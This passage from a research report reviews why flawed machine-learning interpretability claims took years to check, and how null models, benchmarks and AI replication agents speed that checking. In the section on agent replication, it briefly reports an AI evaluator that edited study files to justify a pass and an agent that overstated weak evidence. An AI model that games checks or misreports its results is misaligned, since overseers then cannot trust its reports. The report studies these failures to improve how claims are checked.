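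Metric learning is a harder case for the premise, because public datasets and agreed scores did not quickly expose false claims of progress there. The field trains networks to place similar images close together. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, found that papers from the previous four years had often claimed to more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods, while the real gains were "marginal at best". One widely cited 2017 paper used a network called ResNet50 and claimed huge gains over methods that used the weaker GoogleNet. Before any metric learning, ResNet50 picked an image of the right car model as the closest match 43.5% of the time, against 33.9% for GoogleNet. Most papers had also tuned their methods on the test data. Musgrave and colleagues cite papers that found similar problems in image classification, network pruning, information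 retrieval, recommender systems and generative adversarial networks.

The best-of-n formula is more surprising still, because no experiment was needed to refute it. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from a language model and keeps the one that a scoring model likes best. An influential OpenAI paper of 2020 gave an equation for how far this shifts the distribution of answers, measured by KL divergence:

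KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 4 the formula gives 0.64. But if a model always gives the same answer, picking the best of four changes nothing, so the true divergence is 0. Papers establishing that the formula is only an upper bound appeared about four years later. Schaeffer and colleagues, who describe the case, know of no attempt to recheck the studies that had relied on the formula. They also report the reinforcement learning check, which covered more than 16 prominent papers up to six years old and found that many of the algorithms were not the improvements they had seemed to be.

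The comparison cases have the same selection bias as the interpretability cases, since all of them are known because somebody challenged them. They show that long delays also occur outside interpretability, but not that delays are equally long in the two groups.

A claim that a computer can check completely can be confirmed much faster. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude and written as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for machine-checkable proofs. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that a separate check finished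 the same day, with a second, independently written checker accepting all 1,484,729 declarations that the results depend on.

The claim was therefore first tested after one day, and it passed. Because the claim is mathematical, this shows little about how fast machine learning corrects itself, but it gives a lower limit for the delay. Understanding the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein's 265-page guide for human readers was still a working draft on November 22, and it left the central inequality dependent on thirteen hypotheses that the guide does not prove. Most interpretability claims are also attempts at explanations for human readers, and few have a formal statement that a checker could accept or reject.

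### Data on time to correction

Individual cases won't settle the comparison, and the systematic data mostly don't measure these delays. Schaeffer and colleagues say that peer-reviewed evidence on critiques after publication is scarce, and they rely partly on anecdotes.

*Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (Raff, 2020) is the nearest thing to a survival study of machine learning claims. It builds on one researcher's earlier attempt to reimplement the methods of 255 papers without using the authors' code. The attempt succeeded for 162 papers, and Raff could recover start and end dates for 90 of these. The median time was 53.5 days, but many papers took months or years, and the mean was 218.8 days. Raff treated the failures as right-censored, because a paper nobody has reproduced yet might still be reproducible with more effort. The year of publication made no difference to the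 time needed. But the study measures time from when the researcher began work, and the long delays in interpretability passed before anyone had begun.

Retraction records do measure the delay from publication. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) found a median lag of 41 days for IEEE and 189 days for ACM, two large publishers in engineering and computing, with almost all of their retractions coming within a year. Retractions that fast are unlikely to result from prolonged testing of a claim. They are also weak evidence about machine learning, where retractions are rare.

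Other studies count errors or failed replications but don't record how long they took to surface. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used a language model to look for mistakes in 2,500 published AI papers and found an average of 4.66 per paper, with mathematical mistakes the most common kind. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) examined whether AI studies replicate and what helps them do so. *The worst of both worlds* (2022), a comparison of machine learning with psychology, reports that researchers generally rarely try to refute a claim on newly collected data, and that the original claims failed when they did. If so, machine learning claims normally go unchecked, in interpretability and elsewhere.

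A proper comparison would sample claims from interpretability and from the rest of machine learning before anyone knew the outcomes, then record when each claim was first tested and the result. Joshi and colleagues have done part of this for interpretability. For the 186 claims in their pilot study, they searched citations, code repositories, forum posts and authors' retrospectives, and coded each claim as replicated, partly replicated, failed or without evidence. They coded only replication status, not the date of the first test, and the replication tables are commented out in their analysis script. The study also has no matching sample from outside interpretability.

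## Why the checks came late

Most of the decisive tests used tools that already existed when the original claims appeared. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) made this point about saliency maps in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. Adebayo and colleagues could have reached most of their conclusions about these maps with just random weights and Spearman's rank correlation, a statistic from 1904.

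| Claim | Simple test | What the test needs | Earliest possible date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights explain outputs | Delete a word and see whether the output changes | A trained model | September 2014 |
| Guided backpropagation shows what a classifier used | Draw the map again with random weights | An untrained copy of the model | December 2014 |
| Causal tracing shows where to edit | Edit each fact at several layers | The editing method from the same paper | February 2022 |
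| Contrast-consistent search finds knowledge | Score probes that nobody has trained | Random numbers | December 2022 |
| Sparse autoencoder latents make good detectors | Compare them with a linear probe | Labelled examples | September 2023 |

The last row needs a qualification. Few outsiders could run broad tests of sparse autoencoders until laboratories released trained dictionaries in 2024. But this barrier was fairly low for medium-sized models, since Korznikov and colleagues trained each of their autoencoders in about 12 hours on a single GPU.

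The table was also made with hindsight, since it lists the tests that turned out to matter. In 2014 nobody knew which of many simple experiments was worth a month's work. Still, something other than technology must explain most of the wait. The reasons usually given are a lack of ground truth, convincing outputs, missing baselines and null models, proxy metrics, evidence that fits several explanations, vague claims, weak rewards for checking, and a lack of users who would notice a false claim. Some of these explain why researchers made mistakes rather than why nobody caught the mistakes sooner.

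### The salmon in the scanner

A well-known example of researchers leaving an available check unused comes from neuroscience. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in tens of thousands of small cubes of brain, called voxels, and researchers test each voxel for a response to a task. For *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in the scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They presented the result at a conference in June 2009, according to Murphy's *What a dead salmon reminds us about fMRI analysis* (2009).

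A cluster of voxels in the salmon's brain cavity appeared to respond to the photographs at a common threshold, p < 0.001. A typical scan has about 130,000 voxels, so about 130 will pass this threshold by chance even if none responds to anything. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even at relaxed thresholds.

Every major fMRI software package already included a correction for multiple comparisons. Yet only 193 of 260 relevant studies in the journal *NeuroImage* used one in 2008, and at one conference poster session only 9 of 42 researchers did. Bennett and colleagues suspected that people did not want to risk their results. Researchers also had a respectable reason to hesitate, because a strict correction can hide real effects. Murphy mentions this dispute and adds that Bennett and colleagues were apparently struggling to get their salmon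 paper published.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025) argues that interpretability has the same kind of problem. It uses "dead salmon" for any case where an analysis finds an explanation in a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. For example, a probe on a BERT model with random weights can predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance.

A more careful experiment compared probes on the trained BERT with probes on 100 randomized copies. Every trained layer clearly beat guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. On another task, identifying parts of speech such as noun or verb, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already present in the representations of individual words and remains after passing through random layers. A comparison with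 guessing therefore credits the trained layers with information that was already in the word representations.

The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail, and each has an example among the cases in this report:

- Estimation error: the result depends on chance, such as the random starting point of a contrast-consistent probe.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as when linear probes looked for black and white discs in Othello-GPT.
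- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well, as Farquhar and colleagues proved for the loss of contrast-consistent search.
- Mismatch: the measurement concerns something other than the claim, as when a probe finds information and the researcher concludes that the network uses it.

"The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability" treats non-identifiability as the root problem. The salmon is a poor example of non-identifiability because it illustrates estimation error, which a standard correction removes.

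### Two explanations that fit equally well

One of the two sources of non-identifiability is underspecification, which mainly affects methods that predict something from activations or assign importance to inputs. In the invented example earlier, a unit seemed to identify questions but may only have responded to question marks. If every question in the dataset ends in a question mark, both descriptions fit the data equally well.

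The other source, overdetermination, mainly affects methods that intervene on a network. In these cases the network actually contains several mechanisms, each sufficient by itself to produce the output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example, a network whose input X is 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. One researcher deletes B, sees that the output still equals X, and concludes that the network works through A. Another deletes A and concludes that it works through B.

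| | Output for X = 0 | Output for X = 1 | Output for X = 0 with A forced to 1 | Output for X = 0 with B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Explanation "A alone" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Explanation "B alone" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Explanation "A and B" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three explanations work perfectly on ordinary inputs. Preferring the simplest one doesn't help, because "A alone" and "B alone" are equally simple and swapping the two units leaves the network unchanged. Forcing one unit to 1 while X is 0 separates them, and only "A and B" passes this test. The right intervention is obvious in this network, but in a large one the backup mechanism may operate only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance where to look.

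Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed that trained networks can have this problem too. They trained tiny networks, with two hidden layers of three units, to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The networks were small enough to check every candidate explanation. Many subnetworks reproduced the behaviour without error, and a single subnetwork could be read as several arrangements of logic gates. They also proposed two algorithms and tested whether changing an algorithm's intermediate values had the same effect on the output as changing the matching activations. Both algorithms passed perfectly, each at several places in the network.

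Because the search was exhaustive, this is strong evidence that the usual criteria can fail to single out an explanation, but we can't infer from it how often they fail in large models. Méloux and colleagues also leave open whether anyone needs a unique explanation, since one that lets people predict and control a model well may be good enough.

Non-identifiability helps to explain why several of the claims passed their authors' tests. In causal tracing, for instance, the effect of restoring an activation is well defined, but if several layers can each supply a fact, it does not follow that the fact is stored where the effect is largest. Non-identifiability explains the delay much less well. The proof that any yes-or-no property can satisfy contrast-consistent search takes a few lines of algebra, and anyone could have written it in December 2022. Non-identifiability does help to explain why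 disputes continue after the first test, because a critic can offer a rival explanation without being able to show that the original is wrong.

### When the right answer is known

Researchers most often excuse weak evaluation by pointing to the shortage of ground truth, and the history of graph explainers is a good test of that excuse. Chaszczewicz reviews the histories of graph explainers, saliency maps and attention, and finds the same three stages in each: a demonstration in a simple setting, a new kind of evaluation that exposes serious limitations, and further evaluations that contradict one another.

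Graph networks classify things made of connected parts, such as molecules. GNNExplainer (2019) looks for the small piece of a graph that most influenced the network's prediction. Unlike the papers that introduced saliency maps, the GNNExplainer paper had ground truth from the start. It tested the method on random graphs with a known shape attached, such as a house, and checked whether the method found that shape. Later methods used the same datasets or close variants.

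In 2021 Faber and others pointed out that a network may not use the known shape. If graphs of class A contain one shape and graphs of class B another, a network can detect only the second shape and output "A" whenever it is missing. An explainer that assigns no importance to the first shape is then correct, but the benchmark counts it as wrong. In 2022 Amara and others found that simple baselines almost always beat the sophisticated explainers on the original datasets. Several later comparisons gave conflicting results about which method was best.

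The explainers had ground truth and numerical scores, but a serious challenge to the evaluation still took about two years. The researchers had treated what they knew about the data as the truth about the network. A similar mistake led to the misreading of modular multiplication.

Proxy metrics probably delay checks in the same way, by making an open question look settled. Laboratories could report that sparse autoencoders were getting steadily better at reconstruction while the usefulness of the latents went largely untested. But proxy metrics can't explain the two longest delays, because in the early papers on attention and saliency maps, researchers mostly judged explanations by eye and had no score that could mislead them.

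Missing baselines and null models explain less of the delay than they seem to, because the late check often consisted of running the missing comparison. For example, saying that saliency maps lacked a random-weights control comes close to restating that they went unchecked. It also isn't enough for a control to exist. Bricken and colleagues had a shuffled-weights control in 2023, yet researchers went on using automatic description scores as evidence without one.

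### Convincing pictures and vague claims

Leavitt and Morcos blame pictures for much of the problem. Gradients tend to emphasise edges, and people notice edges in an image, so a saliency map will often look right whatever the model has learned. They advise researchers to be more sceptical of a result the more intuitive it feels. They also cite two studies of whether the maps help people. In 2017 Chandrasekaran and others found that maps did not improve people's predictions of how a network would answer questions about images. In 2020 Alqaraawi and others found only a weak improvement. The 2017 study came out a year before the full randomization tests and is much less famous, perhaps because it had no startling picture.

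Interpretability outputs other than images can also be convincing. Lan and colleagues warn about "minimal circuit stories", in which a few components carry out a whole task, when they are presented without the checks needed to support them.

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) had already observed that papers kept calling models interpretable although nobody had agreed what the word meant, which gave such claims a "quasi-scientific character". Lipton asked researchers to fix a definition and, for explanations produced after the fact, to name an objective and show that the explanation meets it. The paper also complained that machine learning had too little critical writing. The first broad test of attention came 32 months later, so the warning evidently did not lead researchers to start testing quickly.

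Leavitt and Morcos went further and showed how to turn a vague claim into a testable one. Their example concerns neurons that respond selectively to some feature, such as curves:

| Strength | Claim | What could go against it |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function | Nothing definite, since "foundation" has no clear meaning |
| Weak | If selectivity matters, selective neurons should exist | Finding none, which is unlikely |
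| Average | If selectivity is necessary for accuracy, deleting selective neurons should lower it | Accuracy that stays the same |
| Strong | Deleting curve neurons should hurt accuracy on round objects in proportion to their selectivity; if the information is spread across neurons, deleting the matching direction should hurt more | A loss of the wrong size, on the wrong images or from the wrong deletion |

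The claim that attention makes the model interpretable belongs near the top of this table, and researchers tested it after 53 months. The claim that a transformer adds with the Clock belongs at the bottom because it gives a formula for every output, and researchers tested it after five months.

Interpretability papers still word their claims loosely. In the pilot study by Joshi and colleagues, an average of 64% of a paper's claims were worded more strongly than its methods support in 16 papers on circuit discovery, compared with 35% in 7 applied papers. Applied papers tend to describe how well a system performs rather than what happens inside it. Seven language models that graded the claims with the same instructions all agreed on a claim's strength only 34.4% of the time.

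People also have trouble telling whether a paper discloses its causal assumptions. When Lin and Liu had two people code 30 papers for this, the two agreed on only 57% of them. However, the coders had only abstracts and publication details, and a paper may well state its assumptions later in the text.

According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), causal and mechanistic work states falsifiable hypotheses more often than the research Leavitt and Morcos criticised, but it still lacks stable units, predictable effects and clear criteria for failure.

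The field also lacks clear principles for deciding when a finding in one model should hold in another, according to *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025), so researchers may disagree about whether a failed replication in a second model counts against the claim or only limits its scope. In Trott's experiment, which covered nine training runs of each of four small models, attention heads that look at the previous token appeared at very similar points in training, but their positions in the network varied more. A claim about when such heads emerge, such as "after about two billion tokens", is therefore safer to generalize than a claim about where they sit, such as "in layer 3".

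### Who had a reason to check

A false explanation usually causes no failures. A classifier gives the same diagnosis whether or not the heat map beside it is faithful, so the classifier's accuracy can't reveal an unfaithful map. According to Chaszczewicz, clinicians in a 2019 survey saw explanations as a way to justify their decisions, and a misleading explanation can do that quite well.

The cases offer some support for this account. Farquhar and colleagues lost faith in contrast-consistent search after a long attempt to build a deception detector with it, and Google DeepMind's team lowered the priority of sparse autoencoders after trying to use them to detect harmful requests. Both groups needed the method to work on a practical task and noticed when it didn't. ROME fits the account less well. Its users needed it to change facts, and it did, which made the theory about where facts are stored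 look better than it was.

Even studies with real users may not show whether explanations help. Chaszczewicz describes a well-known 2018 study in which five anaesthetists made better predictions with a model's suggestions and explanations. The study didn't test the suggestions alone, so the explanations may have contributed nothing. In two later studies, a single group of experts tried to spot fraudulent card payments. The first found that explanations helped, but the second, which had a slightly different set-up, found no significant difference.

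The incentives of researchers are harder to judge. The salmon paper was difficult to publish, which fits the view that researchers aren't rewarded for checking findings. But leading conferences published the randomization tests for saliency maps and "Attention is not Explanation", and several critics had helped to develop the methods or claims they tested. Researchers may well be rewarded well for refuting a famous claim but little for confirming one or for checking an obscure one. The cases can't show this, because checks that nobody thought worth doing left no record.

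### Small fields, cautious authors and faulty tests

A less critical reading is that nothing went particularly wrong. On this view, the field was small, its early claims were exploratory, and readers took them to be stronger than they were.

Some papers qualified their own claims. Li and colleagues limited their claim about attention to certain tasks, Springenberg and colleagues said that guided backpropagation was not a true gradient, and Bricken and colleagues were agnostic about whether features are a model's real units. Critics sometimes dropped these qualifications, as Jain and Wallace did when they quoted Li and colleagues. Even "The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability" exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to produce hypotheses, from the statistical framework it proposes. A strongly worded finding can also still hold up. Joshi and colleagues describe an unnamed paper that claimed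 to have "fully" reverse-engineered an algorithm. Its methods could not establish that much, but several groups then replicated its findings.

However, calling a hypothesis exploratory excuses the lack of checks only until other people start treating it as a result. That had happened by the time laboratories were training dictionaries with millions of latents, or medical researchers were printing heat maps beside scans. Even if a caveat in the original paper protects its authors' reputation, the claim still needs to be tested.

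A better argument for patience is that early tests can be faulty. The workshop version of the randomization test was unfair to integrated gradients, and the text-by-text search in "Attention is not Explanation" exaggerated how freely attention can vary. If everyone had acted on the first critical result, some reasonable methods would have been wrongly discredited. Researchers spent part of the delay before a claim's main test working out what a fair test would be. But this argument applies only to the delay after testing began, and in the attention case about four years had passed by then.

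### What the cases can separate

One way to test a proposed cause of delay is to look for exceptions, which are claims that researchers checked quickly even though the cause was present, or slowly even though it was absent. The comparison cases from other parts of machine learning add examples of the second kind.

| Proposed cause | Present, but checked within about a year | Absent, but checked late |
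|---|---|---|
| No ground truth | Contrast-consistent search; GPT-4's descriptions of neurons | Modular multiplication |
| Convincing outputs | The Golden Gate Bridge latent | Deep metric learning |
| Missing baselines and null models | Contrast-consistent search | No clear case |
| Proxy metrics | Causal tracing, supported by edit scores | Attention; saliency maps |
| Several explanations fit | Contrast-consistent search; the Clock | Guided backpropagation |
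| Vague claims | Sparse autoencoder "features" | The best-of-n formula |
| Few rewards for checking | Not observable | Not observable |
| No user who would notice | Othello-GPT; the Clock | Deep metric learning |

Six of the eight causes have exceptions in both columns, so none of those six is necessary or sufficient for a long delay. The best-of-n formula is the most striking exception, since nothing about it was vague. These causes may still make delays more likely, but ten or so hand-picked cases are too few to estimate by how much.

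Causes are especially hard to identify from the two slowest cases, attention and saliency maps, because they differed from later claims in several ways at once. Both had persuasive pictures, vague claims and few researchers who specialised in checking them, and both came before the campaigns for falsifiability and before large models were routinely released with their code. Any of these differences could explain why they took longer to revise, and so could the tendency of recent samples to contain only quick revisions. A vague claim with attractive pictures from 2023, or a precise claim from 2014, would help to separate these explanations, provided that whoever chose it did not yet know how long it had lasted.

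The same workshop paper tested integrated gradients, which came with precise axioms, and guided backpropagation, which had none. Integrated gradients drew serious criticism much sooner after its introduction only because it was published later, so the comparison doesn't show whether precise claims attract quicker checks.

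## Faster checks: null models, shared benchmarks and AI replication

Most of the late tests needed no new technology, so the obvious remedy is to run such tests routinely. Since 2024, researchers have written standard statistical tests for interpretability claims, built shared benchmarks, and given some of the checking to AI agents, which are language models that plan and run experiments by themselves.

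A check can show that a study's code runs, that its result recurs, or that its interpretation is right. A result can recur even if its interpretation is wrong. ROME's edits worked even though causal tracing was a poor guide to where to make them, so a perfect replication of the editing results in March 2022 would only have made the claim about location look stronger.

### Tests against random circuits

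A circuit is a small set of a network's components, and of the connections (edges) between them, that supposedly carries out a task. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, October 2024) turned three expectations about circuits into statistical tests:

- Equivalence: on a random input, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to do better. Shi and colleagues allowed anything from 40% to 60%.
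- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's performance.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge that does nothing. Nobody knows in advance which edges do nothing, so the researchers added a random path to the circuit and measured the effect of removing a piece of that.

They applied the tests to six circuits. Two were small programs compiled into transformers, so their mechanisms were known. Other researchers had found the remaining four in trained models. One of these four, the indirect-object circuit, completes "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

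| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated pattern) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Argument names in Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (ending a war after it began) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A pass here means only that the data revealed no fault, which is more likely when there is little data. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often a bad circuit would pass the first two tests.

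These standards are also very strict, so the failures are less damning than they look. A circuit passes a more lenient test if it imitates the model better than at least 90% of random circuits do. With 100 random circuits and the usual 5% significance level, it has to beat 96 of them. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits passed even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's edges. The other two passed against random circuits with 30% of the edges. So all four circuits captured something real, though imprecisely. Removing about half the edges from the greater-than circuit, or about a fifth from the indirect-object circuit, had little effect.

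Researchers often argue that a circuit matters because deleting it does damage. A result from Shi and colleagues casts doubt on this kind of evidence. When they deleted edges by substituting activations from a slightly altered prompt, deleting either of these two circuits did more damage than deleting the whole model. This did not happen when they set the activations to zero instead, so the damage depends partly on the deletion method.

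### Finding the same circuit twice

Those tests take a circuit as given. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, which they first posted in October 2025, asked whether the same procedure would find the same circuit again. They drew 100 new datasets from the original examples, allowing repeats (a method called the bootstrap), and ran the whole search on each. They then compared the circuits in pairs with the Jaccard index:

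J = edges in both circuits / edges in at least one of them

Two circuits of ten edges that share seven have a Jaccard index of 7/13, or 0.54. The average over three models and three tasks was 0.561, so a typical pair overlapped about as much as these two. Circuits changed less when the prompts were reworded, with an index of 0.799. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its index averages above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples.

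Changing the search settings made the circuits less consistent than changing the data did. On the greater-than task in a small Llama model, two reasonable settings gave circuits of 28 and 10 edges that shared only three, for an index of 0.086. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of inputs, so their accuracy gave no reason to prefer either. On the indirect-object task the index fell as low as 0.071, a single shared edge, but that is less alarming because those circuits disagreed with the model on at least 69% of inputs and were already untrustworthy.

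Better estimation would remove only part of this instability. In GPT-2 small, the researchers computed each edge's exact effect and found that it typically varied across inputs by about half its average size. For the fast approximation that people use on larger models, the variation often exceeded the average. More data can reduce the noise in an average, but if a mechanism really differs from one input to the next, the average may not describe how it works on any of them. The Jaccard index also counts all edges equally, so a circuit would look unstable even if its main edges stayed the same and only minor ones changed.

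### Benchmarks with known answers

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, April 2025) fixes the tasks, models and prompts so that researchers can compare methods directly. Anyone can submit a method, and one test set stays private so that nobody can tune a method to it. Its 23 authors include Sarah Wiegreffe, who co-wrote the 2019 defence of attention, and David Bau, who co-wrote the causal tracing paper.

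One half of the benchmark scores methods for finding circuits. It measures how much of the model's behaviour a circuit C recovers:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the gap between the model's scores for two competing answers, N is the full network, and ∅ is the network with every component replaced. The benchmark computes f for ten circuit sizes and reports the average distance from 1. Random circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75, while the best method for each task and model scored between 0.00 and 0.18, which is good evidence that the methods find something.

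The researchers planted a mechanism in one further model, so they could compare each method's answer with the true edges. The slowest method, which tests every edge exactly, had the best proxy score on the indirect-object task in GPT-2, a distance of 0.02. On the planted version of the same task, it did worse than random circuits, with an AUROC of 0.28 compared with 0.44. The best method scored 0.81. Mueller and colleagues suspect that the slowest method did badly because they could run it on only a few examples.

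The other half of the benchmark tests whether a method can find where a network stores a particular intermediate value. For example, adding 17 and 25 requires carrying a one, while adding 30 and 47 does not. If a method has found where the network stores the carried digit, copying that part of the activations from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. On such tasks, a method that learns its directions from labelled examples did best, and sparse autoencoder latents did no better than the raw activation values.

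Every method did badly at finding the carried digit. The methods may have missed it, or the models may not carry digits at all, as Claude apparently doesn't. The benchmark can't distinguish these cases, because it scores a method against a hypothesis about how the model works, and the hypothesis may be wrong.

Training models to follow known circuits removes that doubt, and *InterpBench* (2024) provides 86 transformers trained this way. Early tests for graph explainers instead planted the answer in the data and assumed that the network would use it. The researchers regard InterpBench as a worst-case test because, in their view, a method that fails on these models will not give faithful results on a large one. Passing is less informative, because ordinary training may produce mechanisms that look nothing like a compiled program.

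### Agents that rerun and retest studies

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, February 2026) automated the checking of interpretability studies. Its evaluator, built on Anthropic's Claude Code, first compares a study's plan, code and report to check whether the conclusions match the recorded results. It then runs the code block by block. A fresh session without access to the report repeats the experiment, and another agent checks whether the new results are within 5% of the originals. Finally, an agent has up to three attempts to find the same effect in another model or in new data.

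Bai and colleagues tried this on 30 studies. AI agents had produced 20 of them, half by replicating known findings and half by investigating open questions. The other ten were human-written repositories, including the one for ROME. Three of the authors filled in the same checklists as the evaluator, one person per study. The evaluator's answers matched theirs on more than 80% of items. It found 67 of the 87 failures they found and another 51 that they missed. Two cut-down versions of the evaluator, one limited to the report and one unable to run code, matched the humans only about 45% of the time.

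The studies failed 27.3% of the consistency checks and 60% of the checks on execution quality. The second figure is less serious than it sounds, partly because one of the four execution checks is for repeated code, and the evaluator and the humans agreed on that check only 30% to 40% of the time. A study also failed an item if it failed in any one of three evaluation runs. Agents wrote 20 of the 30 studies, so neither rate describes the published literature.

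Some of the failures were still serious. In one study, the agent wrote that its evidence "strongly supports" a circuit that retained −4.2% of the model's performance. Another study reported a correlation of 0.66 where the rerun gave 0.72, because the original code had silently used only the first 20 examples. The evaluator also had faults, and in early runs it sometimes edited a study's files to justify a pass. But it was faster than the humans, who took 2.2 hours on average. It typically took less than half an hour for an agent-made study and about an hour for a human-written repository.

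Rerunning code repeats the original method along with any mistake in its design. In *Mechanist* (August 2026), Wang, Fang and colleagues avoided this by giving three AI systems a claim from each of 16 recent interpretability papers without the paper or its code, so each system had to design its own test. Human experts scored the researchers' own system, also called Mechanist, at 87.2% for its use of data, 83.3% for experimental design, 92.2% for execution and 86.5% for analysis. Claude Code scored roughly 9 to 13 points lower.

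These scores rate how well the system conducted the tests, not how many of the 16 claims held up. One criterion was whether the system's conclusion agreed with the original paper or, if not, whether the system had plausibly explained the difference. That is reasonable for judging a replication, but it means a system has to justify more when it contradicts a paper than when it agrees.

Agents still have trouble interpreting results. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) had ten agents search a dictionary of 131,072 latents for the one that best represents a concept, such as text in Portuguese. The best agent's latents scored 92.91 at separating texts with the concept from texts without it, close to the 98.92 of latents chosen by experts. The best agent's score for steering the model towards the concept was 31.47, compared with 57.75 for the experts' latents. The agents could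 design good comparisons but often misread the measurements.

### Thousands of papers at once

Agents now check machine learning papers of every kind in bulk. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a 19-day event in which 1,221 people used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers from the 2026 conference. They fully reproduced 266 papers, and in 23% of the papers, an attempt contradicted at least one claim or put it in dispute. But for 242 papers, independent teams got conflicting results.

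One failed replication by an AI agent is weak evidence against a paper. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked four agents to reproduce one central result from each of 100 papers. The best agent reproduced 41% of results when the code, data and trained weights had all been released, 27% without the weights and 15% without the code. Missing files can't explain the failures in the first group, because the researchers had confirmed that those materials were available. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average, which suggests that the agents gave up early.

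The four agents ran on cheaper models, so agents running on stronger models would probably do better. Specialised training also helps. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Hughes (2026) trained a fairly small model that beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on replication tasks it had not seen.

Full replication is still expensive. SAI, a company co-founded by Bai's co-author Chenhao Tan, used agents to rerun the 168 papers that the same conference had selected for talks. The agents reproduced more than 80% of the claims in only eight of the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims, according to 程's *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (2026). Four papers relied on models that are no longer available, so nobody can repeat those experiments. 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) puts the median cost of a full reproduction at about $8,900.

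Auditing code is a more modest check. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an agent compare papers with their code and run small checks where it could. The agent reported 609 discrepancies in 87 papers. Eleven researchers examined 120 of its findings and judged 1.7% incorrect.

### Which revisions would have come sooner

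The table gives a judgement, made with hindsight, on whether each check would have led to earlier revision if it had been routine when the five main claims first appeared.

| Claim | Rerun the code | Vary the data or random seed | Compare with something random | Test on known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights explain outputs | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Saliency maps show what a classifier used | No | No | Yes | No |
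| Causal tracing shows where to edit | No | Partly | No | Unclear |
| Contrast-consistent search finds knowledge | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sparse autoencoders recover a model's features | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first column shows that rerunning the code reproduces the basic measurements in all five cases. The problems were in what people concluded from those measurements, so the most common kind of AI replication would probably have missed them.

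Comparing findings with a random baseline would have saved the most time, up to 46 months for guided backpropagation and 53 months for attention. It would not have helped with causal tracing, whose effects were well above chance but did not show where to edit the model.

Some checks would have passed unreliable methods. Guided backpropagation would do very well on a test of stability, because its maps hardly change even when the whole network does. It also passed Yona and Greenfeld's test with two photographs, where the right answer was known. Attention did well when Pruthi and colleagues tested it on copying and reversing sequences, so it would have passed a benchmark made of such tasks. A laboratory could then have cited that benchmark when using attention to explain a diagnosis, even though the benchmark had not tested that use.

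*MIB* confirmed the negative findings about sparse autoencoders three months after AxBench had reported them, so it didn't speed up their discovery. A faster check would have saved less time for contrast-consistent search, because Roger's random probes came after three months. A planted distractor such as "Banana" could still have revealed the deeper problem in the first month instead of the twelfth.

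Causal tracing is the case best suited to an agent that receives only the claim. "Tracing shows where to edit a fact" is specific enough to almost determine the test that Hase and colleagues published after 11 months, and a capable agent could plausibly run that test in days. "Attention makes the model interpretable" is much less specific. An agent would first have to decide what it means, and people were still arguing about roughly that question in 2019.

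### Claims that arrive faster

AI systems also produce new interpretability claims. Besides testing old ones, Mechanist developed what Wang and colleagues call a "mechanism theory of belief". According to this theory, some attention heads help a model state what is true after it has read someone's false opinion, and others help it report the opinion. Switching off one head in the small model Pythia-1B cut accuracy on questions about the opinion from 0.86 to 0.34, while switching off random heads had little effect.

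This claim came with a random comparison from the start, which attention maps lacked for years. But the researchers also found such heads in a second family of models and took this as a sign that the mechanism is general. Critics have narrowed similarly broad claims before, as with the Clock.

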